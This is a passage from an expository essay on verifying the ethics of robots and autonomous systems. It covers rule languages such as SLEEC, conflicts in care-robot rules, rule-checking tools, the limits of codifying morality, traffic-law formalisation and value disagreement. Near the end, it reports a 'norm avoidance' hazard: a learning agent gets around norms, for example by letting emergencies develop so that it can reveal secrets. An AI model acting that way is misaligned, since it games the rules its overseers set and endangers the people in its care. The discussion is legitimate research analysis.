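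The developers of the program could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. "Lights on" would then have a utility of 0 and "electricity used" a utility of −1. If the program removes only "electricity used", people can still see and leave, so the electricity use is a side effect and the evacuation satisfies condition 4. The total is still +9. In the simplified model, however, the evacuation would still fail condition 3 because no intended consequence is positive, so the designers would also have to list "people safe" as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt.

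Splitting an event into parts like this can also excuse serious harm. In one variant of the trolley problem, somebody pushes a man in front of the trolley to save five others, which the principle of double effect is usually taken to forbid. A modeller could give "man on the track" a utility of 0 and list his death as a separate consequence. Condition 4 would then allow the push, because the man's body stops the trolley, not his death. The program's result depends on how finely the modeller divides events, which the principle doesn't specify.

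Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample to some researchers' suggestion that a program needs no further verification once the people concerned have approved its explicit list of values. Each entry in the model looks reasonable: electricity costs a little, safety is worth much more, and people need light to find the door. The problem appears only when one combines the entries with condition 4, which the developers, who were experts, admit they had not fully grasped. A scenario check exposed the problem, but they argue that many people would have missed it too, particularly those without training in following the logical consequences of such systems.

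### Rules with "when", "then" and "unless"

SLEEC rules avoid utilities and stay closer to ordinary language. The name stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the basic form, in which the parts in brackets are optional:

when *event* [and *condition*] then *response* [within *time*] [unless *condition* [then *other response*]]

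A rule may have several "unless" clauses, called defeaters. If more than one applies, the outermost takes precedence. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users write the rules together. They begin with a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and choose a proxy that the robot can act on, such as obtaining the person's assent. They then link the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken "yes". According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the group starts from simple base rules, adds exceptions as experts raise concerns and conflicts, and stops when the set is stable. A set can be stable only because nobody has thought of another concern.

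Even "unless" is hard to translate into logic. In a standard example, a care robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) points out that earlier formalisations translated "unless" as "or", so the rule became "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed". When the user is undressed, this is true whatever the robot does, so the rule does not stop the robot from opening the curtains. The SLEEC language has a similar problem. If an "unless" clause (a defeater) specifies no response of its own, it only cancels the rule, which removes the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them.

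Assadi and Inverardi rewrite the rule with "if", "then" and "else", including a further exception for users in great distress. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If not, it leaves them closed unless the user is highly distressed. This settles the order of the exceptions, but "dressed" and "highly distressed" are still vague, so they use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A user might give a shirt 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a robe 0.8, and set the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. A shirt and trousers together then count as dressed, as does a robe alone, but one sock and a hat, at 0.12 and 0.11, do not. The robot gets a definite answer, but the moral judgement is now made in choosing the scores and the threshold.

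SLEEC rules can also contain an "otherwise" clause, which engineers use for contrary-to-duty cases. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes of meeting them, or otherwise visit them within the following 5 minutes. Because the clauses apply at different times, Chisholm's contradiction does not arise. But the rule counts as fulfilled if the robot does either, so a robot that never examines anyone but visits every patient 32 minutes after meeting them complies. The duty to examine has become a duty to examine or visit, much like Ross's "deliver or throw away".

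### A fall and a smoke alarm

ALMI is a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help in an emergency, two tasks that its developers chose together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules to show how checking works:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
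|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | it is the user's meal time | inform the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied: then remind them later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | a person is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent: then do not call for 4 minutes |

R2 and R3 can conflict if there is a fire and the person on the floor does not want help. The paper's text describes a no-call period of three minutes, but its table gives four. Suppose the period is four minutes, the person falls at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, and R3 forbids one until minute 4, so the robot must break a rule. If the alarm sounds at minute 3 instead, the robot has until minute 5 and can call once the no-call period ends. The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes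 after the fall.

R3 has a worse problem because it treats an unconscious person's silence as a refusal. Such a person cannot assent, so the condition "does not assent" is true of them. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot never calls for help for an unresponsive person. Strictly, the ban on calling ends after four minutes, but by then no rule requires a call, so a robot that does only what its rules require will still not call.

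The researchers repair both problems with a new rule, R3′. The robot must call within 4 minutes unless the person is responsive *and* does not assent, in which case it must not call for 1 minute. If the person is unresponsive, the exception no longer applies and the robot must call. The robot therefore needs a new ability to detect responsiveness, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking whether the person responds, and the rule is only as reliable as that detection.

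The shorter ban also removes the conflict when the alarm follows the fall. But the alarm may sound first. R2 allows the robot two minutes to call, so it may not have called yet when the person falls. The table shows what happens if the person is responsive and refuses help:

| Alarm | R2 requires a call by | Under R3, no call until minute 4 | Under R3′, no call until minute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes before the fall | minute 0.5 | conflict | conflict |
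| 0.5 minutes before the fall | minute 1.5 | conflict | robot can call after minute 1 |
| 1 minute after the fall | minute 3 | conflict | robot can call after minute 1 |
| 3 minutes after the fall | minute 5 | robot can call after minute 4 | robot can call at once |

R3′ still leaves the robot no way to comply if the person falls between one and two minutes after a smoke alarm that the robot has not yet answered. Calinescu and colleagues describe the running robot as giving the smoke alarm priority over a refusal, which would solve this, but R3′ itself contains no such exception. Adding "unless the smoke alarm has sounded" to the ban would put the priority into the rule, where a checker could examine it.

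The repair also changes what a refusal means. Under R3′, a conscious person who says "don't call anyone" can rely on the robot not to call for one minute. After that, the rule allows it either to call or not. The original four minutes were already a poor substitute for respecting the person's wishes, and the researchers cut them to one because of the smoke alarm, a reason unrelated to autonomy.

Once the rules are settled, engineers can check a robot's design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design that finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker returned a counterexample in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the ingredients three minutes later. After two more minutes, it has established that the person assents, and it calls for help. The call comes five minutes after the fall, one more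 than R3 allows, so the engineers have to revise the design. If a model passes, existing tools can translate it into code for the robot. The check's result holds only if the robot detects the fall and understands the person's answer.

### What rule checkers find

Two kinds of tool look for faults in the rules themselves. One compares rules in pairs, using a model checker. The other, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines the whole set at once. It translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for a history, a timed sequence of events, that satisfies them. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the faults in terms of the set of all histories that obey every rule:

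| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | after some history that breaks no rule, every continuation breaks one | the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and must not open them for 40 minutes after it |
| Redundancy | removing a rule does not allow any new history | "open within 30 minutes" adds nothing if the robot must signal at once and open within 20 minutes of signalling |
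| Over-restrictiveness | no permitted history achieves a listed purpose | the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay for 30 |
| Insufficiency | some permitted history contains a listed concern | nothing forbids the robot to open the curtains while the user is undressed |

The smoke alarm that sounds before the fall is a conflict by this definition, because the robot has broken no rule by waiting. A checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find over-restrictiveness, it needs a list of things the robot must be able to do. To find insufficiency, it needs a list of things that must not happen, and it cannot report a harm missing from that list. In the ALMI case, the tool could show that the robot abandons unresponsive people under R3 only because someone had specified that it should be able to help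 them.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, a hospital triage system and a drone that treats tree diseases. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system. They reviewed the rules by hand first, but the tool still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 cases of insufficiency. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The tool took less than a minute to check each system. Another six reported insufficiencies were false alarms, which the researchers attribute to overly general descriptions of the concerns.

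The conflicts each involved two or three rules and arose only under particular circumstances, which may explain why the reviewers missed them. Insufficiency was the most common fault and appeared in all nine systems. Fixing the faults usually meant adding a rule (60% of the changes) or refining one (23%). The rule writers sometimes had to argue about whether a listed concern was a harm, for example whether patients should be able to disconnect their health sensors.

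These results are good evidence that careful people write faulty rules and that a checker can find many of the faults. They are weaker evidence of how useful the tool would be to outsiders, because the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they did not develop the tool, and there was no comparison group. The tool also misses a class of conflicts that the researchers call transitive, so a set of rules can pass the check and still contain conflicts.

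Later work by many of the same researchers exposed a larger gap. The checkers treat the names of events as meaningless symbols. If one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning, the checker finds no conflict, because it has no information that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning. Feng and colleagues used a language model to suggest such relations for the same nine systems. It generated 103, of which a majority of the experts accepted 53. With these added, the checker found 13 faults that the rule writers' own review and the original checker had both missed. Seven were redundancies, and six were rules that caused a conflict every time they applied. A current language model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but somebody would still have to decide which ones are true of the system in question.

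The same paper shows that faults accumulate quickly when people write rules thoroughly. A lawyer and a doctor, working without a checker, went systematically through the capabilities of Casper, a robot for people with dementia, and wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist used the same method with a checker and ended with 26 rules and none of these faults, though work with the checker took at least twice as long. Each condition had only one pair, so some of the difference may come from the people.

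Rule writers may be unable to fix a fault even after it is found, because a raw counterexample is a string of event names and tocks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain counterexamples in plain English and suggest corrections. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. Both groups repaired all four with the model's help but only two without it, even though they did the unaided task second, after some practice.

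*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) made the checker's reports easier to read by removing irrelevant details. All four people who tried the new version resolved faults faster than with the old one. For conflicts, the new reports also included hints about the missing condition. For insufficiency, they could only list existing rules that mention the same events, which was little help when the list was long. This is to be expected, because fixing an insufficiency often requires a rule that does not exist yet. The tool also reports an insufficiency only if someone has listed the concern. Unless someone had listed an objection to it, the tool would not reveal that ALMI may override a refusal after one minute.

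## Can a finite set of rules cover situations nobody foresaw?

A finite set of rules can give an answer in every situation, because the last rule can be "otherwise, do nothing". But nobody can be sure in advance that the rules will give an acceptable answer in situations their writers did not foresee. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that no list of rules, however long, removes this uncertainty. Others reply that morality is more orderly than this suggests, or that a simple robot needs only a short list.

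Suppose a patient tells a care robot that she has stopped taking her blood-thinning tablets and asks it to keep this secret. The robot can keep quiet or message the nurse. Stopping the tablets could lead to a stroke, so most people would probably want the nurse to know. Small changes to this case would make the decision much harder.

### Why the list may never be complete

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new kind of radiation. Our definition of gold does not settle whether this is gold, because nobody had such a case in mind. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A vague word such as "heap" is unclear in ordinary cases, and we can make it precise by choosing a number of grains. Open texture remains even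 then, because nobody can foresee every case a definition might have to cover.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that better drafting could not solve this, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. People who wanted a quiet park had never considered how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars, so somebody has to choose when the case arises. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in 1958 that even clear cases depend on the purpose of a rule. A working military truck that veterans mount in the park as a war memorial is plainly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant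 to exclude it.

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing accepted that no set of rules could tell people what to do in every circumstance. A rule might require people to stop at a red light and go at a green one, "but what if by some fault both appear together?" Turing distinguished such rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, which describe what a person or machine will do. A robot's program is like a law of behaviour. It determines what the robot does when both lights are on, and a model checker can find out what that is. But if nobody has decided what the robot should do, there is no requirement for the checker to test that action against.

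John McDowell went further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that a good person's understanding of how to act cannot be codified. Whatever code such a person wrote, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike them as wrong, even if they had not changed their mind. He used Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who follows the instruction "add 2" correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, believing this is the same procedure. If even this instruction relies on a shared sense of how to go on, then "be considerate" surely does too. McDowell's argument gives reason to expect exceptions to any code, but it does not show how common they would be, and they might be rare for a robot with modest tasks.

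Jonathan Dancy's particularism offers an explanation for the exceptions. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argued that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. In the same way, the patient's request for secrecy normally counts in favour of silence. But if her son is selling her tablets and has forced her to make the request, it counts in favour of telling somebody. A designer who gives her request a fixed weight will get one of these cases wrong.

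Computer scientists met a related difficulty when they tried to list every factual condition an action needs to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, one needs oars, the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and the boat must not leak. However long the list becomes, anyone can think of another condition. Similarly, sending a message alerts the nurse only if the network works and the nurse is on duty and reads the message, among other conditions. Even a perfect moral rule about when to alert the nurse would not settle when the robot has done so.

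### Principles, defaults and simple robots

Moral generalists believe that morality rests on principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), argue that Dancy's examples are compatible with this, because a principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason. For example, a request for secrecy might count as a reason if the person made it freely and silence does not risk serious harm. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they could not do if right actions had no pattern in common.

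The argument from learning is good evidence that there is something to codify, but it is less helpful to an engineer, because a brain or a neural network can learn a pattern that nobody can write down as a checkable rule. The principle about secrecy handles both the original patient and the one whose son threatens her, but only if the robot can recognise when "freely" and "serious harm" apply, and both expressions have open texture. A generalist can reply that further principles explain these expressions, but McDowell would expect those principles to need interpretation too.

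John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) shows how general rules can have exceptions without listing them all in advance. A default rule supports its conclusion unless another rule defeats it, much like the "unless" clauses in SLEEC rules. The care robot might have two:

- D1: if the patient has asked for secrecy, do not tell the nurse.
- D2: if the patient is in danger, tell the nurse.

D2 has priority over D1. If the patient confides that she dislikes her neighbour, only D1 applies and the robot keeps quiet. If she has stopped taking her tablets, both rules apply, D2 defeats D1, and the robot tells the nurse. To handle a case where the nurse has been stealing the tablets, the designers can add D3, which sets D2 aside when the nurse is the source of the danger, without rewriting the other two rules. But the robot would then keep quiet, which is not a good result either, so they would also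 need a rule for telling somebody else.

In this example, the patient's danger is a reason to tell the nurse in one context but not in another, as Dancy described, yet everything follows from general rules. Horty concludes that the variability of reasons does not establish particularism, and he seems right. Defaults also make the qualification problem manageable in daily life, since the robot can assume that its message will arrive until it has evidence to the contrary. But if nobody has thought of D3, the robot treats a thieving nurse like any other and reports to her. A robot that uses defaults handles an unforeseen exception as if it were the normal case, which is often sensible, but a proof about D1 and D2 cannot show that it is safe.

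A third reply is that robots do not face every situation people do. Calinescu and colleagues begin by listing what a robot can sense and do, because these capabilities determine which norms are relevant. A camera raises questions of privacy, and a robot that can recognise that a patient is unwell must also be able to call for help. The project team can also remove a capability that causes too many problems. If no combination of capabilities and rules is stable, Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping the project as a valid outcome.

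This suggests that a robot with few capabilities needs only a bounded set of rules. If it stores ten yes-or-no facts, it can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 informational states, and a table with 1,024 rows can assign an action to each. A model checker could check such a table almost instantly. Hart himself wrote that rules could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of known features. A simple robot's world meets that condition, at least as the robot represents it internally.

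Very different situations can share a row of the table. If the robot stores only "the patient asked for secrecy" and "the patient has stopped her tablets", it has to treat a patient who stopped on her doctor's advice the same as one whose son took the tablets. Adding a fact separates these cases but doubles the size of the table. The table is complete, but it is correct only if each row's action is acceptable in every situation that shares that row.

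Designers can sometimes arrange this by limiting what the robot offers. For instance, it could tell every patient at the start that it reports missed doses and cannot keep secrets about medication, so that it never makes a promise it may have to break. This is the most useful of the three replies for verification, but some patients will stop confiding in the robot, and nobody will learn about their missed doses. It also works much better for a robot that fetches and carries than for one that holds conversations, because "speak" is a single capability with an unlimited number of uses.

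### Traffic law as a trial

Road traffic should be well suited to formal rules. Drivers have to coordinate within seconds, so lawmakers keep most traffic rules concrete, and the rules rarely depend on what a driver was thinking. Dutch traffic law is also fairly short and stable, yet it still contains exceptions, vague terms and cases in which breaking a rule is justified.

The exceptions are the easiest part. A Dutch police officer's instructions override signs and rules, and traffic lights override signs about giving way. Logicians can express such priorities as defaults, or convert them into explicit exceptions, so that "keep right" becomes "keep right unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs you otherwise". But this only works for known exceptions. Dutch drivers must give way to all other traffic during special manoeuvres such as reversing, and the Supreme Court had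 to decide in 2002 that this rule overrides the other priority rules.

Vague terms are harder to formalise. Dutch drivers must keep "as far right as possible", but this doesn't require them to scrape the kerb. They must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to stop reasonably. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or obstruct traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that breaks no specific rule, and it overrides specific rules when obeying them would be dangerous. Dutch lawmakers therefore dealt with unforeseen situations by adding a rule that requires judgement.

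A designer can choose a policy that stays well within a vague term, such as always leaving a generous gap, without having to capture the term's full meaning. But caution can also break the law. Google once capped its self-driving cars at 25 miles per hour on roads with a limit of 35. Police in California stopped one under a rule against impeding normal traffic because it was driving at 24 with a queue behind it.

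Sometimes a driver ought to break a rule. Many people would find it acceptable to cross a line on an empty road to get past a stationary vehicle. Dutch law also excuses breaking a rule when necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example when a driver carefully goes through a red light with a badly injured passenger. A car verified never to pass a red light could not do this. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes controllers that relax lower-priority rules when they cannot satisfy them all. These controllers can break a rule for a good reason if someone has expressed that reason as a rule and ranked it higher.

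Researchers have measured how far formalisation gets in practice. In one of the larger efforts, Lukas Westhofen and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer and a law firm to formalise German rules for motorway driving (in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). *LawBreaker* (2022) presents a tool that searches for ways simulated self-driving cars break Chinese traffic law. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, built a monitor for Chinese law and tried it on a real vehicle. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used a language model to translate German rules about solid white lines into the logic programming language Prolog.

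| Rules | Number considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German motorway driving | over 160 | 111 formalised, 62% of these completely; most of the rest only define terms |
| Chinese rules for vehicles (*LawBreaker*) | 40 | 37 expressed formally, 21 testable in a simulator |
| Chinese articles on driving (the monitor) | 25, split into 93 rules | 6 selected for testing |
| German rules on solid white lines | 20 | 15 translated correctly |

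The German motorway project shows how a few vague terms can affect many rules. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms that Westhofen and colleagues needed could not be fully defined, but 38% of the formalised rules depended on at least one of them. One such rule requires a driver to "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions that the law does not list, so the researchers wrote two versions of the rule. One identifies cases in which the driver has certainly complied, and the other identifies certain violations. The second applies only to vehicles outside a convoy and travelling faster than 10 metres per second. If a car outside a convoy follows another closely at 5 metres per second, neither version settles whether the driver has broken the rule. Using two versions is an honest way to formalise open texture because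 it leaves the undecided cases visible.

The figure for *LawBreaker* is high partly because of what the paper counted as expressing a rule. For example, one rule says that at a junction without lights, a car must wait until no vehicle with priority is ahead. The formula is short because it uses a ready-made variable for "a vehicle with priority is ahead", and separate code has to work out whether that is true. The tool's language could not express an article that requires drivers to obey ferry staff, since their instructions could be almost anything. The researchers could not test some of the rules, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway tracks.

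Yu and colleagues took their thresholds for vague terms from recordings of human drivers. To distinguish illegally driving on a lane line from changing lanes, they measured how long lane changes take. In 99.04% of cases, the vehicle was on the line for no more than six seconds. For terms such as "impede", they also considered whether other vehicles had to brake or steer. Such thresholds are reasonable for a monitor that should not accuse ordinary drivers, but they describe how people drive, and a court might interpret the law differently. Other researchers choose the relevant factors themselves. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns the British advice to adapt speed to conditions into the lowest of four limits, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility, none of which obviously covers spilled oil.

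All twenty rules in the white-line study come from German court decisions about a single road marking. Courts have ruled, for example, that a driver may not cross the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence, but that cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and oncoming traffic is safe. Probably nobody foresaw these questions when designing the marking. Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and current models would probably translate more than 15 of the rules correctly. But a correct translation can still leave vague terms undefined. The researchers accepted the model's version of a rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and they note that the model often produced terms such as "safe distance" without specifying what distance is safe.

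### When the norms change

Even a complete list of rules would go out of date. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traffic rules differ between cities and change on particular dates, which makes hand-written rule bases expensive to maintain. What counts as good behaviour in a home can change within hours.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), developed a method for changes of this kind. Each context has a guard formula and an update. The guard formula is a logical condition, such as "it is night", that is true when the context applies. The update changes some of the values or background facts in the robot's ethical model. In every cycle, the program takes in new information, returns to a default model, and applies the update for each guard that is true. It then chooses an action that the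 resulting model permits.

One example in the paper is a smart home that checks every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Turning it off scores +1 for saving electricity, while the resulting poor visibility scores −10 in the evening and 0 at night. The total is −9 in the evening, so the light stays on, and +1 at night, so the light goes off. But the example has no context for people being awake at night, so if somebody gets up at three in the morning and turns on a light, the home will turn it off again within ten minutes. The larger case study in the same paper avoids this problem by including a context for "night and people are awake".

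In that case study, the home can turn on the lights, start a games console to keep the children quiet, or evacuate everyone. Dennis and colleagues used the AJPF model checker to prove the following property, in which B stands for a belief and D for an attempted action:

G (B fire → F D evacuate)

The researchers proved that two programs eventually attempt an evacuation whenever they have information that there is a fire. One program maximises utility, and the other first applies Immanuel Kant's principle against using people merely as means. The checker let the guards become true or false in any combination and any order, so the result covers every sequence of the listed contexts, whether the home is noisy, dark or full of people wrapping presents.

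The proof needs a list of contexts because the checker can vary only the guards. Any context without a guard is missing from the model. Suppose the fire is in the corridor outside a flat, and the residents are safer inside with the door shut. No guard distinguishes this from a fire in the kitchen, so the program attempts an evacuation, as the theorem guarantees. The program also treats any condition it has no information about as false, so the fire context does not apply if the program has not detected a fire. The researchers also require that contexts that can occur together never assign different values to the same thing, and they leave conflicting contexts to future work.

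Alternatively, a system can learn which norms apply. Jian and colleagues trained a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to a catalogue of 227 scenario features. It found about 95% of the features that applied to a provision, and about 76% of the features it selected were correct. This should make a system easier to update when the law changes, but an error rate is a different kind of assurance from a proof. The catalogue is also finite, so a new kind of obstruction may not match any feature in it.

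*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines learning with explicit norms. The agent learns its task by trial and error, while software advisors representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. Another algorithm uses data to find arguments for and against an exception, so people do not have to write them all by hand. Alcaraz also identifies a hazard called norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to get around norms instead of complying with them. For example, if the care robot is allowed to reveal secrets in an emergency, it could learn to let emergencies develop when revealing secrets helps it complete its task. The thesis proposes ways to reduce the problem but leaves formal guarantees to future work.

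A proof about a learning system applies to the rules the system had at the time. If the rules change, engineers have to run the check again, and the process that Calinescu and colleagues describe blocks deployment if any stage fails. The size of the model determines whether rechecking is practical. Engineers could repeat the quick check of the aircraft's emergency plans after every change, but the proofs about Asimov's laws with three tasks took days, which is too slow for a robot that learns something new about a household every day.

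Dennis and colleagues suggest re-checking a few important properties whenever a user edits the contexts. If an edit would stop the smart home from evacuating people in a fire, the checker returns a counterexample. This protects users from their own mistakes, as long as the property is still right. Suppose the designers learn about corridor fires and add a context in which people stay inside. The checker will reject the improved version because it no longer evacuates people in every fire, while the old version still passes.

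## Whose norms does the proof enforce when people disagree?

A proof enforces the norms that somebody wrote into the specification, and it is valid whether or not the people concerned accept them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where the drug is illegal. The parents want to handle it themselves, while the law calls for alerting the police. An engineer could build the home to either specification, "alert only the parents" or "always alert the police", and correctly prove that it complies.

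Better reasoning will not necessarily end such a dispute, because people may disagree about which rule applies. Alcaraz quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who denied that people oppose each other over decisions because of "some error of logic or calculation".

### How much people disagree

The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose who dies when a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one scene, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. This preference was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan,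 Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a largely Latin American cluster.

In 2017 a German ethics commission declared that cars must not distinguish between people by age, but players of Awad and colleagues' online game, the Moral Machine, preferred to spare the young. An engineer could prove that a car follows the commission or that it follows the players, but no car can do both. Awad and colleagues do not argue that policymakers should obey the players, who chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The national differences are probably real, though, because countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

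Robots in homes and hotels will more often have to choose whom to help first. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) adapted three of the game's dilemmas to such choices and collected 57,600 decisions from four language models, now outdated, in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the model favoured an option more strongly for the country whose players had favoured it more. They calculated the score by subtracting the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and dividing by the number of all pairs. The models scored 0.086, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overall relation.

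A low score is not necessarily a moral failing, since people might want robots to help everyone by the same rule everywhere. Ng and Kasneci also acknowledge that preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to therapy sessions. More troublingly, they found that some models were inconsistent between settings. When GPT-4o had to give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient, it chose the homeless patient all 100 times in 9 of 16 combinations of country and prompt. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket, it chose the celebrity all 100 times in 14 of 16 combinations. A company that installs such a model also installs its rules about who gets priority, which perhaps nobody chose.

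Other studies find smaller differences between countries. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a street-cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The average answers were 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan on a seven-point scale. This gap is small compared with the standard deviations within each country, which were 1.52 and 1.25. The Japanese participants did feel more physically threatened (3.27 against 2.52). *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), which compares caregivers' views, describes the cultural differences as "relatively limited" and reports frequent scepticism in both cultural groups about robots in psychiatric and children's care. Writing a separate specification for each country would therefore leave much of the disagreement in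 place, because people within each country also disagree.

### Majorities that form a circle

An obvious solution is to vote. Suppose that a care home has to rank privacy, safety and autonomy for a robot that works at night, and that three groups have one vote each:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | autonomy | privacy | safety |
| Relatives | safety | autonomy | privacy |
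| Staff | privacy | safety | autonomy |

Residents and staff put privacy above safety, relatives and staff put safety above autonomy, and residents and relatives put autonomy above privacy. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a circle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

A resident with poor balance gets up at three in the morning to go for a walk. The robot can follow her with its camera on, which violates her privacy; let her go alone, which risks her safety; or block the doorway, which violates her autonomy. Whatever it does, a majority would have preferred another option. The verified aircraft relied on a total order of its principles, and these votes do not provide one.

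The chair of the meeting could force a result by putting two values to the vote and then setting the winner against the third. The winner of the second vote comes first, and the earlier majorities settle the rest:

| First vote | Second vote | Final ranking | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| privacy beats safety | autonomy beats privacy | autonomy, privacy, safety | lets her go alone |
| safety beats autonomy | privacy beats safety | privacy, safety, autonomy | blocks the doorway |
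| autonomy beats privacy | safety beats autonomy | safety, autonomy, privacy | follows her with the camera |

An engineer could build and verify a robot for any of these rankings. Each is identical to one group's ranking, so the chair has in effect chosen which group wins.

In the early 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method avoids such problems entirely. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters (at least two), no method of combining their rankings meets all four of these conditions:

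1. For every possible combination of individual rankings, it produces a complete collective ranking without circles.
2. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
3. The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
4. No single voter's preferences prevail in every case.

Groups can still agree. Three voters can rank three values in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a circle. No circle can arise if an odd number of voters all judge the options by their place on a single scale, such as from most protective to most permissive, and prefer options closer to their own ideal point. Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that meets the other three conditions and works for every combination of rankings.

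Designers can give up one of the conditions. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, violates the third, so adding "dignity" to the list could reverse the order of privacy and safety. In the care home, the Borda count produces a three-way tie. Designers can also do without a complete ranking, or ask how strongly people feel, which the methods covered by Arrow's theorem do not take into account.

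### Ways to settle on a specification

Many projects, including those that write SLEEC rules, ask stakeholders to approve the rules. Engineers can then prove that the robot follows them. But the stakeholders may not be the people whom the robot affects. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) warns that behaviour that is appropriate in one place may seem rude in another. Yet its authors acknowledge that they all work in North America or Europe and had not consulted an expert with a perspective from the global south. They expect to improve the checklist by involving more people. This is a reasonable way to address the narrowness, but a wider group is also likely to disagree more.

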